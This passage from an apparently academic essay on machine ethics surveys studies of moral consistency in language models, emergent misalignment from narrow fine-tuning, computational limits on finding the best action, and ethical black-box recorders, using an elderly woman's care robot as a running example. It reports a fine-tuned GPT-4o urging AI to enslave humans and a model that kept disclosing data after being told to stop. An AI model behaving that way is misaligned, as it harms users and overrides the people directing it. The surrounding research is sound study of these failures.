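Chiu, Lee and colleagues built *MoReBench* (2025) to test how models reason from such features to a decision. For 1,000 moral scenarios, 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria that good reasoning should meet or avoid, each weighted from −3 to +3. Another language model checks which criteria the tested model's written reasoning meets, though that reasoning may not be what produced its answer. The tested models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.

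The researchers found that neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it did. This counts against the view that general ability alone produces moral competence. They also found that models favoured some moral theories, notably Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, and suggest that this may be a side effect of common training methods.

However, the scores are hard to interpret. To check the criteria, the researchers had experts write high-quality reasoning of about 500 words for 30 of the cases, with one group arguing for each of the two possible conclusions. The two groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where a perfect answer scores 1. Reassuringly, neither conclusion had an advantage. But since good reasoning by experts got little more than half marks, a model's low score doesn't show that it reasons badly.

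*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalysed the benchmark and traced part of its sceptical result to how the experts worded the criteria and what they left out. It concluded that current models can identify moral facts and weigh the resulting considerations reasonably well, at least in structured dilemmas. If the criteria partly reward particular wording, this might also help explain why general ability didn't predict the scores.

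Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, make a broader case for current models. They ask whether an AI system could be a person in the political philosopher John Rawls's sense, which requires, among other things, a capacity for a sense of justice. They don't think today's systems have this capacity, but they credit frontier models with "considerable normative competence". They argue that these models can explain the major moral theories at graduate level, pick out what matters in new cases, reason to a judgment and govern their behaviour by long constitutional documents. They add that models do some of this more consistently than typical people when a case is reframed.

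A sense of justice also requires a reliable disposition to act on principles, even when breaking them would benefit the agent. Lists of features and essays about dilemmas provide little evidence of this disposition. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise distinguish a system's observable behavior from the capacities behind it, and doubt that current models have robust moral competence.

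### Deciding the same way twice

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested what models do when they have to act. They placed nine models in three simulated jobs:

- An agent that monitors a chemical plant detects a leak. An engineer asks it to enter an emergency code, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval.
- A support agent has to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down because of the cost.
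- An agent for a financial company has to decide whether to answer a customer's question about personal data directly or link to the privacy policy, as the company prefers.

The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings with the same moral content, at five levels of stakes, and ran every combination 100 times. Both actions in each scenario were defensible, so the researchers didn't mark either as correct. They measured whether a model's choices stayed the same when the wording changed, moved in only one direction as the stakes rose, and were more predictable than a coin toss. In extra versions, where everyone involved agreed on one action and the relevant authority permitted it, they checked whether the model took it. The score for a scenario combines these four measures and has a maximum of 1.

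| Model | Chemical leak | Data question | Expensive plan | Average | Largest shift from rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
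| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

The last column gives each model's worst case. At one level of stakes in one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action in nearly every run with one wording and in almost none with another. It is hard to think of a moral view on which this difference is acceptable.

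The differences between the columns may matter more for a general agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfect on the chemical leak but did very poorly on the data question. These models have no separate modules for chemical plants and customer service, yet a good result in one job was little evidence of a good result in another. Results also varied within a single job. On the data question, GPT-5.4 always took the agreed action when everyone agreed, but its choices were unstable when they didn't. Three scenarios are too few to show how common such gaps are.

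A model can also score high without good judgment. Several of the smaller models scored very well by doing what the engineer asked, however high the stakes were. On the data question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored openness so strongly that it kept disclosing details after the legal team had reported errors in the documents and the customer had asked to read the policy instead. Libert and colleagues warn that training to raise these scores could make the models rigid.

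They didn't test any people, so their results don't contradict Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's claim that models are more consistent than humans. A model could be more consistent than most people and still not consistent enough to leave alone with Annie.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rank conflicting values consistently. They asked GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama which of two wrongs was worse, where each wrong violated a different value, such as loyalty or fairness. If a model treats A as worse than B and B as worse than C, it must also treat A as worse than C for any ranking to fit its choices.

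Of 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a ranking, but only 8 did so firmly, with the model at least 90% likely to follow the ranking on every pair. Six of those 8 came from GPT-5.2. When the researchers swapped the order in which the two wrongs appeared, the results changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. A holist like Dancy could accept that the ranking of values varies from case to case, but not that it depends on which one comes first. (People's moral choices show order effects too.)

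Averaging hid all of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices, four of the five models seemed to share nearly the same sensible ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. But these average rankings matched none of the individual sets of choices, so robot designers who relied on such an average would be relying on a ranking the model never followed.

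All five models answered without reasoning first, and models that reason before they answer can reach different conclusions. None of these evaluations included the strongest models of December 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4). These newer models may well do better, but we can't extrapolate from the older models' results because each study used its own method. The MoReBench results are also a reason not to assume that moral reasoning improves at the same rate as mathematics.

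Libert and colleagues see two possible explanations for the instability, and current evidence fits both. A model may have a coherent policy that the wording of a case partly obscures, and better training could then bring it out. Or it may have no such policy, because a language model's choices inherently depend on wording. Designers would then have to rely on restrictions outside the model.

### How narrow training spreads

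If moral behaviour draws on general abilities, training a model in one area should affect how it behaves in others. Betley, Tan and colleagues found a case of this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the trained model's answers were seriously bad. Some recommended that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

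In another version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The assistant supplied the same kind of code, but the bad behaviour didn't spread. The change seems to have depended on whether the examples showed an assistant willing to harm its user, since the code alone wasn't enough to cause it.

The designers of a care robot could run into the same problem. Suppose they train its language model to get patients to take their pills, using examples that play down side effects. The model might learn to talk this way only about pills, or it might also become less honest about Annie's money. Tests about medicine wouldn't show which had happened.

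Good behaviour can also generalise from one task to another. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

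This is discouraging for anyone who plans to train a language model on many verdicts from one domain. It is more encouraging for designers who can also supply the reasons behind the verdicts, since reasons are more likely to apply in other domains, but that approach isn't reliable yet. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

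These findings are compatible. The effects of narrow training sometimes spread far beyond its subject and sometimes hardly spread at all, and designers can't yet reliably predict which will happen.

### Modules inside a network and outside it

Dargasz could repair the rescue network in her simulated robot without changing how it behaved on bridges, because the two tasks had separate networks. A language model has no such boundaries, so training it on privacy changes connections that it may also use for medicine or driving. If one team tests how the model handles privacy and another team then trains it on something else, the first team can't assume that its results still hold and has to test the whole model again.

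The same lack of boundaries could let a general model connect Annie's request for secrecy with her neighbour's pressure. Isolating the part that deals with privacy, if anyone could do it, might prevent the model from making that connection.

Designers can instead keep several complete models separate and combine their outputs. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues did this in *Modular Pluralism* (2024). They joined a large general model to a set of smaller ones, each trained on text from a different community, and used them in three ways:

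- To present a range of views, each small model comments on the question and the large model combines the comments into one answer.
- To answer from a particular perspective, the large model selects the comment that best fits that perspective and bases its answer on it.
- To reflect the opinions of a population, the large model works out how likely it would be to give each answer after reading each comment. The system then averages these probabilities, with more weight for larger communities.

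If a modular system neglects a community, its designers can train one more small model without changing the others. A single network lacks this advantage. For example, a care robot could have small models trained on nursing practice, privacy law and the views of older people, and a hospital could replace the privacy-law model when the law changed.

Feng and colleagues wanted to represent what different people think, which is not the same as deciding what to do. Suppose 60% of people would message Annie's daughter and 40% would stay silent. A robot that matched this distribution would betray Annie's confidence in six cases out of ten, choosing at random rather than because of anything in her situation. Libert and colleagues would give it a low score for predictability.

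A later paper by Feng and others, *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (2025), sorts the ways of combining language models by how much the models share. In systems that share the least, the system chooses which model should answer a question. In systems that share more, models exchange text or pool their probabilities for the next word. In those that share the most, engineers merge the models' weights into a single network, so the parts can no longer be replaced separately.

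When models exchange text, the large model usually has to decide which of the small models' comments to include in its answer and how much weight to give them, so a correct warning from the privacy model has no effect if the large model leaves it out. The small models will also phrase their comments differently each time, and Libert and colleagues found that rewording alone can reverse a large model's decision. Designers can at least test for this easily by rephrasing and reordering the comments and checking whether the robot still keeps Annie's secret.

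## Can the best action be found in a complex moral situation?

If we require a machine to find the best action, we assume that one exists and that the machine could find it in time to act.

### Is there always a best action?

The best action is at least as good as every alternative, so a ranking must compare it with all of them. If a robot has a finite number of options, can compare every pair, and its comparisons never form a cycle (such as A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A), then at least one option is best.

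Ties are only a small problem for finding the best action. If the robot can save only one of two strangers and nothing distinguishes them, both rescues are tied for best and either is permissible. The designers still have to decide how the robot breaks the tie, because one that always saved whoever its camera detected first might favour tall people.

Incommensurable values are more of a problem. Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both, as seems true of Annie's health and her privacy. We can still compare such values in some cases. For example, preventing a stroke matters more than keeping a missed vitamin pill private. But some options seem too different to rank.

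Suppose the robot can keep Annie's secret or bluntly tell her daughter, and after careful thought neither seems better. The two options aren't equally good, because if they were, any small improvement to one would make it the better option. Telling the daughter gently is slightly better than telling her bluntly, yet it still doesn't seem better than keeping the secret.

When neither of two options seems better and they don't seem equal either, one conclusion is that they are incomparable. The philosopher Ruth Chang instead holds that such options are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In Chang's best-known example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, but Mozart was clearly more creative than some very bad painter. We can imagine a series of painters from the bad one up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. Chang argues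 that a single small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Critics reply that small steps can add up, just as a heap of sand eventually stops being a heap if we remove one grain at a time.

Others deny that there is a fourth relation. John Broome thinks "better than" is vague in these cases, and some philosophers think one option is better but we can't tell which. The difference matters in practice for a robot, because more facts about Annie might help if it merely doesn't know which option is better, but it could go on collecting facts forever if the options are on a par.

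A weaker target avoids much of this difficulty. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* one, to which no other is better. A finite list always has a maximal option as long as "better than" never runs in a circle. If you start with any option and switch whenever another is better, you can never return to one you have left, so you eventually stop at a maximal one. In Annie's case, choosing a maximal option rules out telling her daughter bluntly, because telling her gently is better, but it still allows either telling her gently or keeping the secret.

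The robot then needs a way to choose, and it must remember which options it has already rejected. Otherwise it could plan to tell the daughter gently, switch to silence because that is no worse, and then switch to telling her bluntly because that is no worse than silence. Each change looks permissible, yet the robot ends up with an option worse than its first.

Moral dilemmas raise a different problem. In a genuine dilemma, an agent ought to do one thing and ought to do another, but can't do both. Many philosophers deny that such dilemmas are possible. They argue that if I ought to do A and ought to do B, then I ought to do both, and if I ought to do both, then I can. Anyone who believes in dilemmas has to reject one of these steps.

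Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that dilemmas don't show our principles to be inconsistent, because there are possible circumstances in which we could obey them all. We therefore have a reason to arrange our lives so that our principles don't conflict. A designer could apply this advice by not letting the robot promise to keep a secret it might have to reveal.

A dilemma can still have a best option if one wrong is less serious than the other, but that option is still unacceptable. If a robot reports only that it chose the best action, it doesn't tell Annie that the action was also unacceptable. She may be entitled to know that, and perhaps to an apology.

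### How hard is the search?

Suppose the designers have settled on a standard and some action is optimal by it. Computer scientists measure the difficulty of finding that action by how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. A problem of size *n* is *tractable* if some procedure always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as every problem for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Nobody knows a fast procedure for any NP-hard problem, and nearly all computer scientists believe there isn't one, though this is unproven. For an *undecidable* problem, no procedure gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

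In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) applies these ideas to the calculations that moral theories seem to require. He starts with an agent that can look up the value of any outcome in a single step. Choosing the best of *n* actions then takes about *n* steps. If the agent considers several values, such as pleasure and fairness, and can add them together, the number of steps is only multiplied by the number of values.

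Usually, though, an agent can take more than one action. Four possible actions combine into 15 plans, or 64 if the order matters. Ten combine into 1,023, or 9,864,100 if the order matters. If each action always contributes the same value, the agent can simply include every action that does some good. If actions affect one another and their joint values follow no pattern, it has to check every plan, because any of them might be the best. Real moral views do follow patterns, but the search may still be hard. Even if actions interact only in pairs, finding the best plan is NP-hard in general.

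The agent also has to predict what its actions will cause. Stenseke illustrates this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which and with what probabilities. His network describes a runaway trolley using eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the operators are stressed and whether someone pulls the lever. A computer can easily handle eight variables, but for networks in general, calculating a probability is NP-hard, even approximately. The calculation is tractable if each event depends only on the one before it. One method also gives fast approximations if no probability in the network is very close to zero, but that condition excludes rare disasters, which a care robot especially needs to foresee.

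The agent often can't observe everything that matters. For example, Annie may have taken her pill while the robot was in another room. In the standard model for such cases, the agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and updates these probabilities after every observation. It can then value an action, such as asking Annie, partly for the information the action would provide. Finding the best policy for a limited number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*, which computer scientists believe is harder than the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in every case.

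Stenseke also describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. The babysitters know what the children they are watching are doing, but the unwatched children may be getting into mischief. In the general version of this problem, it is intractable to find a way of dividing attention that is guaranteed to be even roughly close to the best.

A machine that follows rules can act in one step if it stores the right response to every situation, but somebody has to work out those responses, and the machine has to recognise which situation it is in. "Do not harm others" mostly means avoiding collisions for a self-driving car, whereas a robot in a classroom could harm a child in many ways. Some logics for reasoning about obligations are undecidable, and the tractable one that Stenseke describes can express much less.

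Researchers disagree about whether rules are easier to compute than consequences. Stenseke reports that Lindner and colleagues (2020) could check a plan against deontological rules in time proportional to the plan's size, while the utilitarian check was PSPACE-complete. An earlier analysis by Reynolds, *On the computational complexity of action evaluations* (2005), put consequentialism and deontology in equivalent complexity classes. Stenseke thinks such comparisons depend on what we take each theory to require. For example, a robot that applies the Golden Rule by consulting everyone's preferences has more to compute than one that consults only its own. Consulting everyone takes 80 billion steps if there are two actions and 8 billion people with five preferences each. A modern computer can handle that many steps, but nobody could give it all those preferences.

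Learning moves the work to an earlier stage. A trained machine can respond quickly, but the "no free lunch" theorem shows that if every possible pattern is equally likely, no learning method is better than any other at predicting new cases. A learner has to assume something about how new cases resemble old ones. One formula gives a number of random examples that is enough once it does:

*n* = (1/ε) × ln(*H*/δ)

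Here *H* is the number of principles the learner considers, one of which must be correct, ε is the acceptable error rate, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. MedEthEx's 18 cases have two possible verdicts each, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to assign the verdicts. By this formula, a learner that considered all of them would need 155 examples to have at most 10% errors with 95% confidence, though only 18 different cases exist. MedEthEx needed only four examples. It considered only principles of a certain simple form, and the experts' verdicts happened to fit one. Most of the reduction came from assuming that the correct principle has this form, and no complexity result can establish whether that assumption is morally sound.

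Stenseke concludes from this that "perfect moral machines are impossible". The conclusion is persuasive if a perfect machine must guarantee the best action in every possible situation, but it is much less of an obstacle to a machine with four possible actions and known outcomes, which can compare all 15 plans.

Most of these results also concern the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a set of places is NP-hard, yet in 2006 William Cook and colleagues proved that a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip was the shortest possible. Ordinary moral cases may also be easier than the worst ones, though someone would have to show this for the cases a particular robot will meet. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke says moral decision-making requires intractable computations "unless constraining factors are introduced", and advises readers to take the theory "with a pinch of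 salt" because machine learning often works better than anyone can explain. He also thinks people face similar limits, so the results are no reason to leave the hardest cases to us.

### Does the halting problem rule out moral machines?

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues for a stricter limit on explicit ethical agents that learn their principles from examples. These agents must determine whether an action has some moral property, such as being permissible, and whether it is consistent with all their earlier commitments.

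In Passamonti's thought experiment, a military drone has already decided to strike an airbase. Civilians then gather beside it, and the drone must decide whether to abort. If its calculations never end, it will carry out the strike, because that was the last action it chose. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that could predict whether the drone will reach a decision. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Passamonti infers that we can never be certain the drone will decide. Since he thinks a moral agent must decide in all circumstances and in time, he concludes that the drone isn't one.

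Turing's proof rules out a single checker that works for every program, but it doesn't follow that we can't know whether a particular moral machine will reach a decision. It is often easy to prove that a particular program stops. MedEthEx, for example, stops after comparing two actions on three duties. A standard neural network that learns from examples does a fixed number of calculations for each output, so we can know that it will finish even if nobody understands how it reaches its answer. Passamonti argues that, because what these machines learn is inscrutable, we can't know whether they will decide, but this doesn't follow either.

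Engineers can also add a timer that makes the drone abort if it hasn't reached a decision after two seconds. Passamonti could reply that a drone that aborts because time ran out hasn't made a moral choice. Even if that's right, its designers made one when they chose to have it abort rather than strike. Arkin's governor likewise holds fire by default. Passamonti also assumes that a human operator in the same position would always decide, but people sometimes freeze.

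Passamonti grants that many of the drone's decisions may be computable. His argument does support a warning to designers that no single tool can determine whether any moral program they might write will always finish, so they have to write programs that they can prove will finish. He says he reaches Stenseke's conclusion with simpler mathematics, but most of Stenseke's results concern problems that a computer would solve eventually, though too late to be useful.

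### What modules do to the search

Modules can make a search far shorter. Suppose Annie's robot plans her week by making thirty yes-or-no choices, such as whether to invite her daughter on Tuesday. These choices have 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible combinations. At a thousand per second, the robot would need more than twelve days to examine them all, which is longer than the week it is planning.

Now suppose the choices form three blocks of ten, with one module each for health, company and housework. Each module has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to examine, and examining all 3,072 takes about three seconds.

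Choosing the best version of each block separately is sure to give the best week only if the blocks don't interact, meaning that the week's value is the sum of the blocks' values and no choice in one block limits the choices in another. But suppose the health module scores a morning pill at 5 and an evening pill at 3, while the company module scores a morning visit at 6 and an evening visit at 5. The pill makes Annie drowsy for a few hours, which takes 4 off the total if her daughter visits then.

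| | Morning visit | Evening visit |
|---|---|---|
| Morning pill | 5 + 6 − 4 = 7 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Evening pill | 3 + 6 = 9 | 3 + 5 − 4 = 4 |

Each module picks the best option by its own standard, but the combined plan is the third best of four. A shared limit has the same effect. For example, the best versions of the three blocks might together need six hours of the robot's time when its battery lasts four.

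Designers can keep much of the saving if only a few choices connect the blocks. Suppose five of the health choices affect company and housework, and there are no other connections. The robot can try all 32 settings of those five. For each setting, it searches the 32 combinations of the other health choices and the 1,024 combinations in each of the other blocks:

32 × (32 + 1,024 + 1,024) = 66,560

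At a thousand per second, that takes just over a minute, and the result is still optimal. But the designers must know all the connections, and moral reasons can interact in ways they didn't expect, as when pressure from a neighbour undermines Annie's request for secrecy.

### Is it acceptable, and is there anything better?

Suppose the robot has a plan for the week, and a plan is acceptable if Annie gets every essential dose, she sees a friend at least once, and every promise to her is kept. Someone can check whether the robot's plan is acceptable by going through it once. To confirm that no plan is better, they have to rule out 1,073,741,823 others, although finding one better plan is enough to show that the robot's plan isn't the best.

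The robot can stop searching before it has checked every plan if someone can prove a limit on how high any plan could score. If the limit is 95, the robot can stop once it finds a plan that scores 95. Cook and colleagues similarly proved that their route was the shortest by calculating a length that no route could beat. Without such a limit, aiming for a maximal option instead of an optimal one doesn't help, because the robot still has to check that no other option is better.

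The difference between an acceptable action and the best one also depends on the moral theory. Some utilitarians think that only the best action is permissible, so confirming that a plan is acceptable means confirming that nothing better exists. When acceptability depends on consequences, checking even one plan can be difficult. Stenseke reports that Lindner and colleagues found that checking plans against principles based on avoiding harm was intractable in general.

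### Standards for agents with limits

The economist Herbert Simon proposed that agents with limited time and knowledge should *satisfice*, which means choosing an option that is good enough. If one plan in a hundred is acceptable and a robot tries plans at random, it will need about a hundred attempts on average to find one, whether there are a hundred thousand plans or a billion.

The usual objection is that a satisficer may settle for an acceptable plan when a better one would take no more effort. If the robot notices that moving the visit would spare Annie a wasted afternoon, it seems wrong not to move it. A sensible design would find an acceptable plan first and then use any remaining time to improve it.

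Another standard is approximation with a known bound. In the example of the pill and the visit, suppose an engineer knew that drowsiness could lower a plan's total by at most 4. Separate modules choose the plan with the highest total before that reduction, so the engineer would know in advance that their plan could score at most 4 below the best one (it scored 3 below).

A bound can even help with a problem that is undecidable. Suppose each day is worth between 0 and 1, and each day counts for 90% as much as the day before. All of the future together is then worth at most 10, and everything after the first 60 days is worth at most

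0.9⁶⁰ / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.018

If the robot finds the best policy for 60 days and ignores later days, it loses at most 0.018 out of 10. That search may still be slow, but it is no longer undecidable. However, this approach relies on the questionable moral assumption that Annie's well-being a month from now counts for only about 4% as much as her well-being today.

Stenseke concentrates on exact solutions partly because anyone who uses an approximation has to justify how close is close enough. In one of his examples, the best solution is worth 100 and the best approximation only 50. Even an approximation guaranteed to be close to the best solution can involve a serious wrong, since a plan might achieve 99% of the possible total value for a hundred people by sacrificing one of them.

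The "bounded morality" of Kanwal and colleagues is a more general standard for limited agents. They represent a moral situation as a network of people, or other things that matter, with links between those that affect one another. An agent's moral *breadth* is the number of people and links it represents separately, and its moral *depth* is the number of steps ahead it looks. Both use up a limited budget. In their simplified model, breadth *b* and depth *H* must satisfy

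α*b* + β*bHᵖ* ≤ *B*

where *B* is the budget and α, β and *p* describe how expensive breadth and depth are. If α, β and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 100, an agent with a breadth of 10 can look 9 steps ahead. With a breadth of 20 it can look 4 steps ahead, and with a breadth of 50 only one. The model leaves out the cost of searching through possible plans, which Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge can grow exponentially, though it may grow much more slowly when most effects are local.

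An agent's *regret* is the value of the best possible action minus the value of the one it chose. Kanwal and colleagues illustrate this with a social network of two extremists, two moderates and a fifth person who connects them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at first but cause resentment that fades slowly. The values are negative because they measure harm:

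| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator that looks two steps ahead sanctions all three people, with a regret of about 0.32. Looking ten steps ahead is enough to avoid this mistake. But a moderator that groups the extremists and the connector together has to treat them alike, so it can't choose the better option however far ahead it looks.

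Annie's robot could make either mistake. If it looks only one day ahead, telling Annie's daughter gets Annie to take the pill. If it looks further ahead, it may foresee that Annie will stop confiding in it and hide the next missed dose. And if it treats "the family" as one person, it can't tell the daughter without also telling a son whom Annie has good reason to distrust.

Kanwal and colleagues use the same two dimensions when they treat moral theories as efficient strategies. In what they admit are caricatures, act utilitarians favour breadth, while contractualists, who ask whether anyone affected could reasonably object, consider fewer people in more depth. Virtue ethicists act on dispositions they acquired earlier, without looking ahead. Deontologists save effort by refusing to consider forbidden actions.

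Regret can only be measured against a best possible value. If keeping Annie's secret and telling her daughter are on a par, no number measures how much the robot loses by choosing one over the other. Kanwal and colleagues also assume that the agent already knows what matters and how its actions will affect people, so its regret comes only from limited breadth and depth, but a real robot will also be wrong about some of these things.

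A robot usually can't calculate its own regret either, because it would first have to know the best action, and then it could just take that action. But it can sometimes work out an upper limit on its regret, as the engineer did with Annie's pill. The robot can act if the limit is low, but a high limit is a reason to think longer or ask someone, provided Annie can safely wait.

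## What can explanations and decision records show?

However carefully a robot chooses, people will sometimes question what it did. Suppose Annie finds out that her robot told her daughter about the pill she refused. If the designers prepared for this, the robot has kept a record of the decision:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 08:14 |
| Inputs | Annie refused her pill. She asked for her family not to know. Dose on the packet: 50 mg (photo attached). |
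| Options considered | Stay silent; ask again in an hour; message her daughter |
| Modules consulted | Health: risk from a missed dose 0.82. Autonomy: no sign of pressure or confusion. Privacy: valid request for secrecy, which covers her daughter. |
| Rules applied | Tell a relative if the risk is above 0.70. Keep valid requests for secrecy. |
| Priority used | Telling a relative outranks secrecy (chosen by the care company, version 3) |
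| Action taken | Messaged her daughter at 08:15 |

An engineer can use this to find the faulty component. In the photo, the dose on the packet is 5 mg. The health module's score was correct for 50 mg, so the fault is in the software that reads labels.

The engineer can then replay the case with the dose corrected and everything else the same. The risk score falls to 0.20, the rule about telling a relative no longer applies, and the robot asks Annie again in an hour, so the misread label changed the robot's decision. This test only works if the company has kept the modules and settings as they were at 08:14, because anything the robot has learned since then could also change the result.

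The record also helps to assign responsibility. The supplier is responsible for the label reader's mistake, and the care company is responsible for choosing the priority. How much blame each deserves depends on facts outside the record, such as whether the supplier had warned the company that the label reader was unreliable on small print.

Other failures are much harder to find this way. The robot never considered calling the doctor, although Annie's request covered only her family. Replaying the decision won't add that option to the list, so somebody has to think of it. The entry "no sign of pressure" means only that the robot didn't detect any. If a neighbour pressured Annie while the robot was charging in another room, the record would look the same.

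The record also cannot establish whether telling a relative should take priority over keeping a secret. If the engineer reverses the priority and replays the original case, the robot keeps the secret, which proves only that the priority affected its decision.

### A flight recorder for robots

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a standard device for keeping such records in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). Like an aircraft's flight data recorder, the ethical black box continuously stores what the robot senses and does, along with relevant internal data. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that it should store the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, so that an investigator can discover exactly why the robot decided wrongly. This is realistic for a governor like Arkin's, which applies rules that an engineer can read. But the internal states of a large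 neural network are long lists of numbers, so storing them wouldn't explain much by itself.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for the recorder. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. By default, it might store motor and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten. When its memory is full, it overwrites the oldest records.

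One field holds a code for the robot's decision and a short reason for it. In the sample record, a wheeled robot's left turn has the code 0020 and the reason "obstacle detected". The field is optional, so a robot could meet the draft standard without recording any decisions. A record that includes the field can still omit the reason. The draft also has no field for rejected options or for disagreements between modules, although manufacturers can add fields.

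Another weakness is the checksum, a number calculated from each record to reveal whether it has changed. The draft proposes a non-cryptographic checksum, which is good at catching accidental damage, but someone who deliberately alters a record can calculate a new checksum to match. A manufacturer may have a motive to alter records this way.

In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Winfield, Winkle and colleagues work through a fictional accident to show how investigators would use the recorder. Rose, an elderly woman, climbs on a chair in her kitchen and falls, and her care robot doesn't call for help. The recorder contains no trace of the fall, but it shows that the robot repeatedly lost its connection to the hub that links it to the sensors in her home. It also shows that the robot asked aloud for help with the connection, probably from someone who didn't understand the problem.

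Much of the other evidence comes from people. A cleaner tells the investigators that she wipes the whole robot with disinfectant, which has almost certainly damaged its sensors. The investigators also learn that Rose hadn't put on her alarm bracelet that day. They draw a diagram of causes and test each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. Wearing the bracelet would have made no difference, because it also relied on the hub. Their main recommendation is a backup connection.

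The researchers invented both the accident and the evidence, so this example illustrates the method but doesn't test it. They have since staged mock accidents. In one, volunteers acted out an accident involving a wearable robotic frame, and other volunteers investigated it using interviews and the recorder's data (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024).

Aviation investigators may use what they collect to improve safety, but not to punish anyone or support a legal claim, which encourages people to speak openly. Annie's record would probably have to serve both safety and legal purposes, and a care company that expects to see it in court has a reason to record as little as possible. The record is also a privacy risk, because it contains the secret Annie wanted to keep.

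### Extracting the reasons for a verdict

A decision record may list hundreds of facts when only two or three determined the decision. HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) is a software library that can identify those few. Its users write each moral principle as a logical formula and model the situation, including the possible actions, what each would cause, and how good or bad the results are. An action is permissible under a principle if the principle's formula is true of it.

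Lindner and Möllney's *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* added a way to explain these verdicts. A *sufficient* reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict under the principle. A *necessary* reason is a minimal condition without which the verdict would have been different.

In their example, a trolley is about to kill person 1. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it, but then it will kill person 2. HERA applies a do-no-harm principle, which permits an action only if it causes nothing bad. An action causes a result if both occur and the result wouldn't have occurred without the action.

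Pulling the lever is impermissible, and HERA finds one sufficient reason with two parts:

Bad(death of person 2) and Causes(pulling, death of person 2)

Each part is also necessary. If the death weren't bad, or if pulling the lever didn't cause it, the principle would permit pulling.

HERA classifies leaving the lever alone as permissible, although person 1 dies. Its explanation is that refraining doesn't cause the death, which follows from its designers' assumption that refraining never causes anything. Many people would object that the bystander could have saved person 1. The explanation still describes HERA's reasoning accurately, which makes the questionable assumption easy to find. With the same model, HERA would permit Annie's robot to stay silent however ill she became.

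Explanations are harder to give when more than one reason is enough to settle the verdict. Suppose messaging Annie's daughter would betray a confidence and also start a family quarrel. Under the do-no-harm principle, either harm is enough to forbid the message, so the verdict would change only if both were absent. If the robot mentions only the confidence, Annie may wrongly conclude that it would have sent the message if she hadn't asked for secrecy. Lindner and Möllney describe the same problem in a case where pulling a lever kills two people.

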